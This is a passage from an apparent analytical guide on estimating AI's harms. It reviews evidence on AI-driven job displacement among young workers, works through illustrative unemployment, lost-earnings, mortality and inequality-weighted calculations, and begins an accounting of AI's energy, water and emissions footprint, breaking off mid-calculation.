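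Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would be if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The gap was 15% when the researchers first measured it in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

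The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Counts of layoffs would therefore miss much of the effect, as they would at the insurance company that stopped replacing its claims clerks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to separate two ways of using AI. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the model, but it did not fall in the same way where people mostly work with the model. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since a general downturn in office work would probably affect both kinds of occupation.

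### Objections to the payroll evidence

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and the job market for young graduates may have worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

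Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed jobs, youth employment in them rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has fallen about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom. But the boom had ended by November 2022, so it can't easily explain the remaining 17 points. Higher interest rates don't explain much either, because the gap hardly changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and it kept growing after rates peaked.

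Some of the decline may still have started too early for AI to be the cause. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, finds that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and attributes the earlier decline mainly to other factors. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate study by Tucker that found less hiring of young people in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few companies could have reorganised around a chatbot that quickly, and after adjustments some of these trends may predate ChatGPT.

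A study from Denmark raises a more serious doubt. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers there, but no link between the decline and whether a firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing young workers, firms that use it should be cutting more of them than firms that don't. Firms may stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, and growing firms may be more likely to adopt it, which would hide the cuts. Neither explanation is strong enough to dismiss the result.

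The American gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the survey shows a gap of 2.2 points between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data. ADP's customers are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also attribute part of the difference to recent changes to the survey's population weights.

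Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll data in 2022, and about 57% of those were in the two most exposed groups, which makes 4.2% of all jobs. If employment in these jobs is 21 points lower than it would have been, and the same is true across a country with 160 million employees, roughly 1.4 million jobs are missing. If the true gap is only a sixth as large, as the national survey suggests, the figure is about 240,000. If AI didn't cause the gap, it may not have displaced any of these jobs.

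Even 1.4 million would overstate the number of people without work. A graduate who becomes a care worker because no firm will hire her as a programmer is still employed, though she may have lost income. The comparison counts her twice, because she lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in the others.

### Studies that find little effect

Anthropic looked for displacement in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has changed similarly in the two groups, and the small difference is not statistically significant.

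The test could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. One percent of a quarter of 160 million workers is 400,000 people, so the test could miss several hundred thousand displaced workers. The result rules out an office-work recession on the scale of 2008, which would double unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%. It doesn't rule out the shortfall in the payroll data, especially since the survey often lists no occupation for young people who have never had a job. Anthropic did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022. That result is only just statistically significant, and older workers show no such decline.

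Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports a different test, by researchers at Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in occupations exposed to it should fall. That share was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later update from Yale, summarised in Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market the data isnt showing it*, found that people from exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed for longer either. There is little other evidence on the last step of the chain.

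One study does find broader harm. According to Lund and colleagues, Dominski and Lee re-rated occupations' exposure as AI improved and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in the most exposed occupations by early 2025. This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, though differences in how the two teams measure exposure may explain part of the gap.

National statistics at the end of 2026 are also mixed. The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, which hardly suggests mass displacement. But *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year.

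Together, the studies make it unlikely that AI had put millions of Americans out of work by late 2026, but they are consistent with AI having closed off some first jobs for graduates. They cannot show what would happen if employers widely adopted current models, because they measure the effects of earlier models and of adoption to date.

### From exposed workers to unemployment

An analyst can combine the steps of the chain by multiplying them, as in the model of cyberattacks. Every figure in this example is an illustration. A country has 160 million employees, 30% of them in highly exposed jobs. Half of those work for employers that adopt AI, and 15% of this last group lose their jobs or miss out on jobs that would otherwise have existed:

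160 million × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.15 = 3.6 million displaced workers

The effect on unemployment depends on how quickly this happens and how long each person is out of work. If displacement is steady, the number out of work at any moment is:

Extra unemployed = people displaced per year × average years out of work

Suppose the 3.6 million lose their jobs over five years and each takes six months to find another. Then 720,000 people would lose their jobs each year, and about 360,000 would be out of work at any one time. In a labour force of 170 million, which also includes the self-employed and people looking for work, this would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A government could easily mistake this increase for normal variation.

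If all 3.6 million lose their jobs within one year and each is out of work for a year, nearly all of them are unemployed at the end of that year. The unemployment rate then rises by about 2.1 percentage points, ten times as much for the same number of displaced workers. In practice, faster job losses and longer unemployment reinforce each other, because people take longer to find work when many others are looking.

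The calculation can also be run backwards to check predictions of high unemployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Going from 4% to 10% in this country would require about 10 million extra unemployed people at once. If each was out of work for a year, employers would have to displace 10 million people in one year, or more than 40% of the 24 million in exposed jobs at adopting employers. If each was out of work for two years, displacing 5 million a year would be enough. The prediction would therefore come true only if AI spread well beyond today's exposed jobs or left people unemployed for a very long time. Both could happen if AI became good at most of the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

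The inputs are very uncertain. Suppose the exposed share could be from 20% to 40%, the adopting share from 30% to 70%, and the displaced share from 5% to 30%. The lowest values give 480,000 displaced workers and the highest give 13.4 million. The displaced share, the least understood input, accounts for more than half of this 28-fold range on a log scale. Studies that follow individual employers before and after they adopt AI would narrow the range more than better exposure scores would, if they could also account for why those employers adopted it.

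The result is the number of people AI displaces, excluding any jobs AI creates. An analyst who wants the net change in employment has to subtract those jobs, but the register should still record gains and losses separately.

### What economists forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and several hundred members of the public. Their main measure was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It falls when people give up looking for work, while the unemployment rate leaves those people out.

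Participants forecast each outcome overall and under each of three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a useful assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

| Economists' median forecast of participation | 2030 | 2050 |
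|---|---|---|
| Overall | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. An ageing population would lower it even without AI, so AI can't account for the whole fall to the 55% forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore compare that forecast with the one for the slow scenario, 59.2%. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 10 million jobs. They warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so this only approximates AI's effect.

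The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Combining their full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress gives about a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. The economists also disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so most of their disagreement would remain even if they learned that AI progress will be rapid.

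These forecasts may need adjusting. Few of the nearly 5,000 experts the researchers contacted took part, although weighting the economists to match the invited group made little difference. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, so the probability of the rapid scenario may be higher than 14%. Labour force participation had already fallen to 61.8% by November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which is half the decline the economists expected by 2030, in less than two years. Retirement could explain much of this fall, but the forecast for 2030 now looks cautious.

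### Partial and near-complete automation

Estimates from economic models vary even more than those from surveys. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the saving on that work. For example, using made-up numbers, if AI affects 5% of the work over ten years and makes it 15% cheaper, the total gain is 0.75%, or about 0.07% a year. His estimate is small because he thinks most exposed tasks are low in value or too hard for AI to do reliably.

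The economist Anton Korinek instead models an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. As Karger and colleagues summarise it, productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. Wages collapse because employers won't pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. If AI can do an accountant's weekly work for $50, a human accountant can't charge $1,500 for it.

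Acemoglu and Korinek largely agree about the economics and are describing different stages of automation. When AI does 90% of the tasks in a job, people still have to do the other 10%, and their time may become more valuable because each person can produce far more. Workers lose that protection once AI does every task. Employment could therefore hold up for years while AI improves and then fall quickly. A forecast that extends the current trend would miss such a fall, and low displacement in 2026 is only weak evidence against it.

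Nobody knows how close AI is to that point. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, as Sarma and colleagues report. Part of the 69-year gap comes from researchers expecting slow adoption. Some of it probably comes from how the questions were worded, because logically a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should take over every occupation fairly soon afterwards.

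*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argues that the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast organisations and people change. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Many of the economists in the forecasting study reasoned the same way, noting that electricity took decades to raise productivity. If the 3.6 million workers in the worked example were displaced over 20 years instead of five, unemployment would rise by about 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.2.

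The argument is weaker if AI can fit into a company without much reorganisation. Gupta and Kumar expect AI agents to coordinate whole workflows themselves, and the need for people to do this is one of the things that has protected jobs such as paralegal work. New companies can also avoid reorganising by starting with AI and few employees, then taking customers from older firms that were slow to change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI have fewer and more senior staff. Their own payroll sample would largely miss this kind of displacement, because it contains few very small firms and excludes new ones.

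### The job displacement entry

Because the main disagreement is about which kind of future to expect, the register should show separate scenarios. The entry below covers five years in the same imaginary country of 160 million employees. The probabilities are the economists' rounded figures for AI progress, and everything else is illustrative.

| AI progress | Probability | Exposed × adopting × displaced | Workers displaced | Average time out of work | Rise in unemployment |
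|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 30% × 30% × 5% | 0.7 million | 6 months | 0.04 points |
| Moderate | 47% | 30% × 50% × 15% | 3.6 million | 6 months | 0.2 points |
| Rapid | 14% | 50% × 70% × 30% | 16.8 million | 1 year | 2 points |

The probability-weighted average is 4.3 million displaced workers. More than half of it comes from the rapid scenario, so doubling that scenario's probability from 14% to 28%, and lowering the other two in proportion, would raise the average to about 6.4 million. A labour ministry should therefore put as much effort into judging how likely rapid progress is as into refining the middle row.

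Each row also needs its own range, because the economists disagreed widely about the effects of any given level of AI. The ministry can narrow these ranges by tracking three figures every quarter: hiring of workers under 26 in exposed jobs, the share of employers that hand over whole tasks to AI, and how long people from exposed jobs stay out of work. If hiring keeps falling but people find other work as quickly as before, the moderate row is probably about right. If time out of work also starts to rise, the ministry should move towards the bottom row's assumptions without waiting for the unemployment rate to change much.

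## Estimating the harm done by job loss and inequality

In the moderate scenario for the imaginary country, AI displaces 3.6 million workers. The harm depends on what happens to them afterwards. Someone on $60,000 a year who finds a similar job within six weeks loses about $7,000, while someone who has to accept 30% less pay for 15 years loses $270,000. The register therefore needs to include the magnitude of the harm as well as the number of job losses, in units such as lost earnings, deaths or time out of work. Economists have studied how much harm job loss causes for decades, though almost always among people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

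### Lost earnings

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, matched Pennsylvania workers' earnings histories with information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms in the early and mid-1980s lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings in the long term. The losses began before the workers left, so comparing their new pay with their pay in their final year at the firm would understate the harm. The losses varied little by age and sex, but more by local job market and former industry.

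*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men aged 50 or under who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who lost their jobs when the firm cut at least 30% of its workforce. In the first year, men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25% less than similar men who kept theirs, and men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less. Ten to twenty years later, the gaps were still about 10% and 15–20%, respectively.

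To turn these yearly losses into one figure, Davis and von Wachter discount later losses by 5% a year and add up 20 years:

Present value = L₁ + L₂/1.05 + L₃/1.05² + … + L₂₀/1.05¹⁹

L₁ is the loss in the first year, L₂ the loss in the second, and so on. In an invented example, a worker who used to earn $60,000 a year loses $15,000 in the first year and $6,000 in each of the next 19. The losses add up to $129,000, but their present value is about $87,500, or 1.46 times the worker's former annual earnings.

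The real average was 1.4 years of earnings for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. If the 3.6 million displaced workers in the illustration each earned $60,000, their total losses would be:

3.6 million × $60,000 × 1.4 = $302 billion

3.6 million × $60,000 × 2.8 = $605 billion

The higher total requires a deep recession as well as displacement by AI. Displacement alone would raise unemployment in this country from 4% to about 6%, even if all 3.6 million workers lost their jobs within a year. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was between 6% and 7% lost 1.58 years of earnings, and the same loss per worker would make the total $341 billion. But displacement and recession may well coincide. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs research which found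 that firms cut a disproportionate number of routine jobs during downturns.

### Whose losses these are

Davis and von Wachter studied men who made up only about a third of male employees aged 50 or under in the industries their data covered. They also give averages for other groups.

| Group, with at least three years in the job | Loss in years of former earnings | Loss as a share of expected future earnings |
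|---|---|---|
| Men aged 21–30 | 2.1 | 9.8% |
| Men aged 31–40 | 1.2 | 7.7% |
| Men aged 41–50 | 1.8 | 15.9% |
| Men aged 51–60 | 1.8 | 24.0% |
| Women aged 21–50 | 1.5 | 10.9% |

*The figures cover 20 years after the job loss, except for men aged 41–50 (15 years) and 51–60 (10 years).*

Men in their twenties seem to lose the most in the middle column because their former earnings were low and would have grown. Men in their fifties lose much more as a share of what they could have expected to earn. An analyst who multiplies a group's years of lost earnings by a salary therefore needs to use the salary of the same age group.

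None of these groups includes people who never get hired, and the payroll evidence suggests that AI's main effect so far has been to close off first jobs. A graduate in that position has no former earnings to lose, though she may earn less for years. Suppose half of the 3.6 million are young people who miss out on a job and each lose half a year of a $40,000 salary, while the other half lose 1.4 years of $60,000. The total is then $187 billion instead of $302 billion. (The split and the young people's losses are invented.)

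Other evidence suggests that losing a job to technology is worse than losing it for other reasons, because the worker's skills lose value at the same time. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skill requirements in online job adverts to measure how occupations had changed. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills required for new jobs in their old occupation move to lower-paid occupations where they can still use the skills they have.

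Goldman's economists followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades and reached a similar conclusion. Lichtenberg reports that the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less over ten years than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest, because they changed occupation more easily. These estimates are for people who lost a job, so we can infer little from them about graduates who can't find one.

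*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates how many workers exposed to AI would struggle to adapt if they lost their jobs. It scores 356 occupations on workers' savings, their age, how easily their skills transfer and how many jobs are available nearby. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average ability to adapt. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptability, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Analysts can use this ranking to decide which groups need separate estimates of harm, but it doesn't predict losses in dollars.

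The estimated losses also depend on the comparison group. Davis and von Wachter compare displaced workers with people who stayed in their jobs. Including people who resigned or were dismissed outside a mass layoff in the comparison group lowers the estimated losses by about a quarter. That would reduce $302 billion to roughly $227 billion, although Davis and von Wachter think the higher estimate is closer to the truth.

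### The cost to other displaced workers

Each displaced worker can also make things harder for the others. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually automates 35% of work but only a limited number of people can retrain each year. If most of the adoption takes about 15 years, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. If it takes about four years, 26% do, because workers wait longer for retraining and earn less afterwards.

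In Levy Yeyati's model, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition causes losses worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker bears 1.22 years of that loss, and people who have to wait longer to retrain bear the other 1.29. Doubling the country's retraining capacity cuts the loss to other people to 0.31 years. Levy Yeyati had no measurement of actual capacity and tried a range of values instead, so the model is better evidence that retraining capacity matters than of how much each displacement costs.

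The 2.51 figure applies to one additional worker at the busiest moment, so multiplying it by 3.6 million workers would be a mistake. Adding 1.29 to Davis and von Wachter's 1.4 would also be wrong. Levy Yeyati leaves out the value of skills that are useful only in the old job and counts time outside the labour force as worth 58% of the lost earnings.

### Deaths and unhappiness

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the employment records of Pennsylvanian workers to death records from 1980 to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs and still 10–15% higher twenty years later. If the increase lasted for life, it would reduce their life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years, according to Davis and von Wachter. They call Pennsylvania in the early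 1980s a very bad case.

Job loss also raises mortality in countries with generous benefits. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a Danish study of plant closures in which mortality was 79% higher in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher 20 years later. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* found that firm closures in the Netherlands raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

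A large percentage increase in mortality can be a small increase in the risk of death, because few people of working age die in any year. Suppose 900,000 of the 3.6 million displaced workers are men with long service, and 0.3% of them would normally die each year (invented figures). An increase of 50–100% would mean between 1,350 and 2,700 extra deaths in the first year. The Dutch estimate would mean 5,400 over five years. The register should report the number of deaths rather than a dollar value, because choosing that value is a separate decision. It should also list the effect on the other 2.7 million as unknown, since these studies don't cover women or people with short service.

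Surveys of life satisfaction and surveys of daily mood may give very different estimates of how much unemployment harms the same people's happiness. Chan and colleagues report that unemployment substantially lowers life satisfaction, by more than the lost income can explain. But some research finds that unemployed people's average daily mood is about the same as that of people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure and many people don't enjoy working.

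The harm also depends on whether people chose to stop working. Most retirees are satisfied with their lives, but the 20–30% who feel they were forced to retire do much worse. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same, apparently because nobody expects them to work any more. If AI displaced most people at once, the stigma of not working might fade, so today's studies could overstate the harm per person. They are a better guide to a future in which AI displaces some people while most of their neighbours still have jobs.

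Time out of work is a reasonable unit for the register. If the 3.6 million people are unemployed for an average of six months, they spend 1.8 million years out of work in total. The analyst can add a sentence on life satisfaction, but converting it into dollars and adding it to lost earnings would count some of the harm twice, because part of the dissatisfaction comes from having less money.

### Places, public budgets and politics

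When many people in one area lose their jobs, shops lose customers and other residents suffer too. The best-known evidence comes from research on imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some areas faced much more competition from China because of the goods their factories made. They used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of this competition from changes in American demand. Areas with more competition had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period.

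The register shouldn't rely on the number of jobs in an area. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, used records for 2000 to 2019 and found that employment in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010. Most of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there. The original workers mostly stayed where they were and never fully recovered their earnings. A better measure would follow the people who lived in the area before the job losses.

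AI may cause less regional damage, because office work is less geographically concentrated than factory work. Some places could still be vulnerable. Manning and Aguirre find that the most exposed and least adaptable workers make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and state capitals in the Mountain West and Midwest than elsewhere. Comparisons between areas miss nationwide effects, such as lower prices, so they are a poor basis for estimating net harm.

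Job losses also reduce tax revenue and increase spending on benefits, but adding these amounts to the $302 billion loss would count the same money twice. If displaced workers would have paid a quarter of the $302 billion in tax, the government bears about $75 billion of the loss and the workers bear the other $227 billion. Benefits likewise shift part of the workers' loss to taxpayers. A finance ministry needs these figures for its budget, but the only additional harm is the cost of administering benefits and any damage done by the taxes that pay for them.

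Political effects are the hardest to measure. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) links industrial robots to a fall in workers' chances of moving into better-paid occupations. When people's expected lifetime earnings decline, they invest less in housing, get less education and are more likely to support populists. AEI, an American think tank, doubts that imports from China could have caused a populist backlash on their own. It calculates that the imports eliminated about one more manufacturing job in 22 in a more exposed area than in a less exposed one, or four to five jobs per 1,000 people of working age. This is a fair objection to claims that trade alone changed American politics, though a small number of voters can decide a close election.

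### Who gains, and how much their gains count

Besides making goods cheaper and firms more profitable, AI may raise other workers' pay. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models an economy in which AI simplifies tasks, so less skilled people can do jobs previously closed to them. In the model, moderate AI progress raises average wages by 28% and reduces the ratio of high wages (at the 90th percentile) to low wages (at the 10th) by 24%.

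Those figures assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adopting it, which are highest for less skilled workers, the rise in average wages shrinks to 0.3%, though the wage ratio still falls by 15%. The size of the offsetting gain therefore depends heavily on the assumption about adoption. The model also assumes a perfectly competitive labour market, so it's probably a better guide to wages than to how long displaced workers stay out of work.

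Levy Yeyati estimates that speeding up AI adoption from about 15 years to four would be worthwhile only if AI eventually raised labour productivity by at least 7.2%. The gain is 4.1% in one scenario based on OECD research and 9.4% in another, so it isn't clear whether the faster transition would be worthwhile. The calculation gives displaced workers' losses no extra weight.

Some analysts do give extra weight to poorer people, because a dollar usually matters more to someone who has fewer of them. A common formula is:

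Weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) sets how strongly the weights favour poorer people. If η is 0, every dollar counts equally. If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone who earns $30,000 as for someone who earns $60,000. The table uses η = 1 and a reference income of $60,000 for the displaced workers and for two groups who gain. All gains and losses are present values over the same 20 years.

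| Group | Income | Gain or loss | Weight | Weighted gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | $60,000 | −$302 billion | 1 | −$302 billion |
| Customers | $75,000 | +$200 billion | 0.8 | +$160 billion |
| Owners of firms | $240,000 | +$250 billion | 0.25 | +$63 billion |
| Total | | +$148 billion | | −$80 billion |

*Invented gains and incomes, for illustration. The weighted total allows for rounding.*

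Without weights, AI makes the country $148 billion better off, but with them it does $80 billion of harm. The net effect changes sign when η is about 0.5. The right value of η depends on how much someone cares about inequality, so data can't determine it. The analyst should therefore publish the unweighted figures and the value of η at which the conclusion changes, so that a minister can make that judgment openly.

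A net gain of $148 billion means that the people who gain could fully compensate the displaced workers and still be better off, but they may not do so. If the government taxed away $302 billion of the gains and gave it to the workers, weighting would hardly matter.

### Losses among people who keep their jobs

AI can also harm workers without displacing them. An employee who knows that software could do her job is in a weak position to ask for a raise. In the illustration, 24 million people have exposed jobs at employers that adopt AI, and 20.4 million of them keep their jobs. If weaker bargaining power leaves their pay 2% lower than it would have been, they lose about $24 billion a year. Over 20 years, the present value is $320 billion, which is more than the displaced workers lose. (The 2% is invented.)

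Their employers or customers gain the same $320 billion, so the country's unweighted net gain doesn't change. But the gross harm more than doubles, so an analyst who counted only displaced workers would miss over half of it.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, can fall even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. Suppose output in one industry rises from $100 billion to $120 billion while total pay stays at $60 billion. The industry's labour share falls from 60% to 50%. In dollars, the workers are $6 billion worse off if their pay would have risen to $66 billion without AI, and no worse off if it would have stayed at $60 billion. Inequality between workers and owners has grown either way. This would not appear in wage statistics, and it could happen alongside the narrower wage gaps that Althoff and Reichardt predict.

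### Recording gross and net harm

The register should give gross harm first, then the gains, then the net result. For the imaginary country, the magnitude part of the entry might look like this.

| Item | Illustrative entry | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers' lost earnings | $302 billion; $605 billion in a deep recession | Gross harm |
| Lower pay for workers who keep their jobs | $320 billion if pay is 2% lower for 20 years | Gross harm; others gain the same amount |
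| Time out of work | 1.8 million years | Report separately |
| Deaths | 1,350–2,700 in the first year among men with long service; unknown for others | Report separately |
| Lost tax revenue | $75 billion | Already part of lost earnings |
| Gains to customers and owners | $450 billion, apart from the savings on pay | Gross gain |
| Net result | $148 billion gain; a loss if η is above about 0.5 | Excludes deaths and unhappiness |

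The earnings estimates already account for what displaced workers earn in their next jobs. If displaced workers fill jobs that AI creates, adding their wages to the gains would count those wages twice. Only other people's extra earnings should be added to the gains.

Some effects are better described than quantified. Davis and von Wachter review evidence that children do worse at school after a parent loses a job, and that sons whose fathers' earnings fall permanently tend to earn less themselves. An analyst could describe this effect and name the families most at risk, but estimating its size for job losses caused by AI would mean guessing how many displaced workers have children, how old the children are and how much income each family loses. People also disagree about whether political effects are harms at all. One voter may regard support for a populist party as damage to democracy, while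 another sees it as a reasonable response to losing a career. The register can include changes in how people vote, but it should not include severity scores for them.

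## Estimating environmental damage from AI

Environmental damage from AI is easier to estimate than the harm of lost careers, because the work is mostly accounting. The analyst multiplies three quantities:

Damage = activity × resources per unit of activity × damage per unit of resource

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions, each answer uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, and each kilowatt-hour causes 8 cents of climate damage. The answers would use 300,000 kilowatt-hours and cause $24,000 of damage. The hard parts of a real estimate are deciding what to count and finding figures that companies often keep private.

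### What to count

Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. For an AI model, this includes making the chips and servers, building the data centre, training the model, answering users, cooling the machines and scrapping them. Much of the pollution comes before anyone uses the server, so the analyst has to spread it over the server's working life. As an invented example, suppose making a server releases 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the server answers a billion questions before its owner scraps it. Each answer then accounts for 0.003 grams. If the owner scraps it after half that many, the figure doubles.

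The French company Mistral AI commissioned one of the fullest environmental assessments of a language model. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that training Mistral's Large 2 model and running it for 18 months released greenhouse gases equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. It also depleted minerals by as much as mining about 280 kilograms of gold. Each 400-token reply (roughly 300 words) adds emissions equivalent to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Carbone 4, a consultancy that worked on the study, found that making hardware accounts for a significant share of the total impact, but that this share is hard to measure because manufacturers publish so little data.

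In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used to run the Gemini chatbot, including idle backup machines and cooling, and divided it by the number of prompts. Their estimate was narrower, leaving out training, outside networks and users' devices. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, released 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. Google still cites the energy figure in 2026, but notes that nobody has independently verified it.

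On these figures, a reply from Mistral releases 38 times as much carbon dioxide as one from Gemini, but much of the gap comes from the accounting. Mistral uses the location-based method, which applies the average emissions of the local grid. Google uses the market-based method, which gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. This credit lowers Google's emissions from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 345 grams, a Gemini prompt would release about 0.09 grams, and a Mistral reply would release about 12 times as much. Longer replies, a less efficient model and a broader count of hardware could explain the rest of the gap. The water figures differ by a factor of about 170, partly because Google counts only the water its data centres consume.

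### What the 2026 disclosures add

The choice of method matters even more for whole companies. The figures below come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, and from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

| Emissions in 2025, million tonnes | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased energy, location-based | 15.1 | 12.0 |
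| Purchased energy, market-based | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Servers, buildings and other capital goods | 9.0* | 9.0 |

*\*Includes a small amount from the use of products Alphabet sold. Microsoft's year ended in June 2025.*

Emissions from making equipment and buildings are about three times those from running them when calculated with the market-based method, but lower than those from running them when calculated with the location-based method.

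Market-based emissions figures can also change sharply when the power supply has changed little. Microsoft's market-based emissions rose by 945% in a year, while its electricity use rose by 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) explains that Microsoft had largely stopped relying on certificates from existing renewable projects, which don't necessarily lead to new projects. An analyst who saw only the 945% rise might conclude that Microsoft's electricity had become much dirtier.

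These totals don't separate AI from email, maps or online storage, so they are good evidence about the companies' growth but can't show how much of it AI caused.

### Why small prompts and large totals are both correct

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, models data centres' electricity use mainly from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, rather than by counting prompts, as its *Energy demand from AI* explains. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts the figure for AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh, so AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the total.

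It may seem impossible for prompts that use 0.24 Wh to add up to 155 TWh, and in fact they don't. Ritchie repeats an IEA calculation that assumes 10 billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 = 3.65 TWh a year

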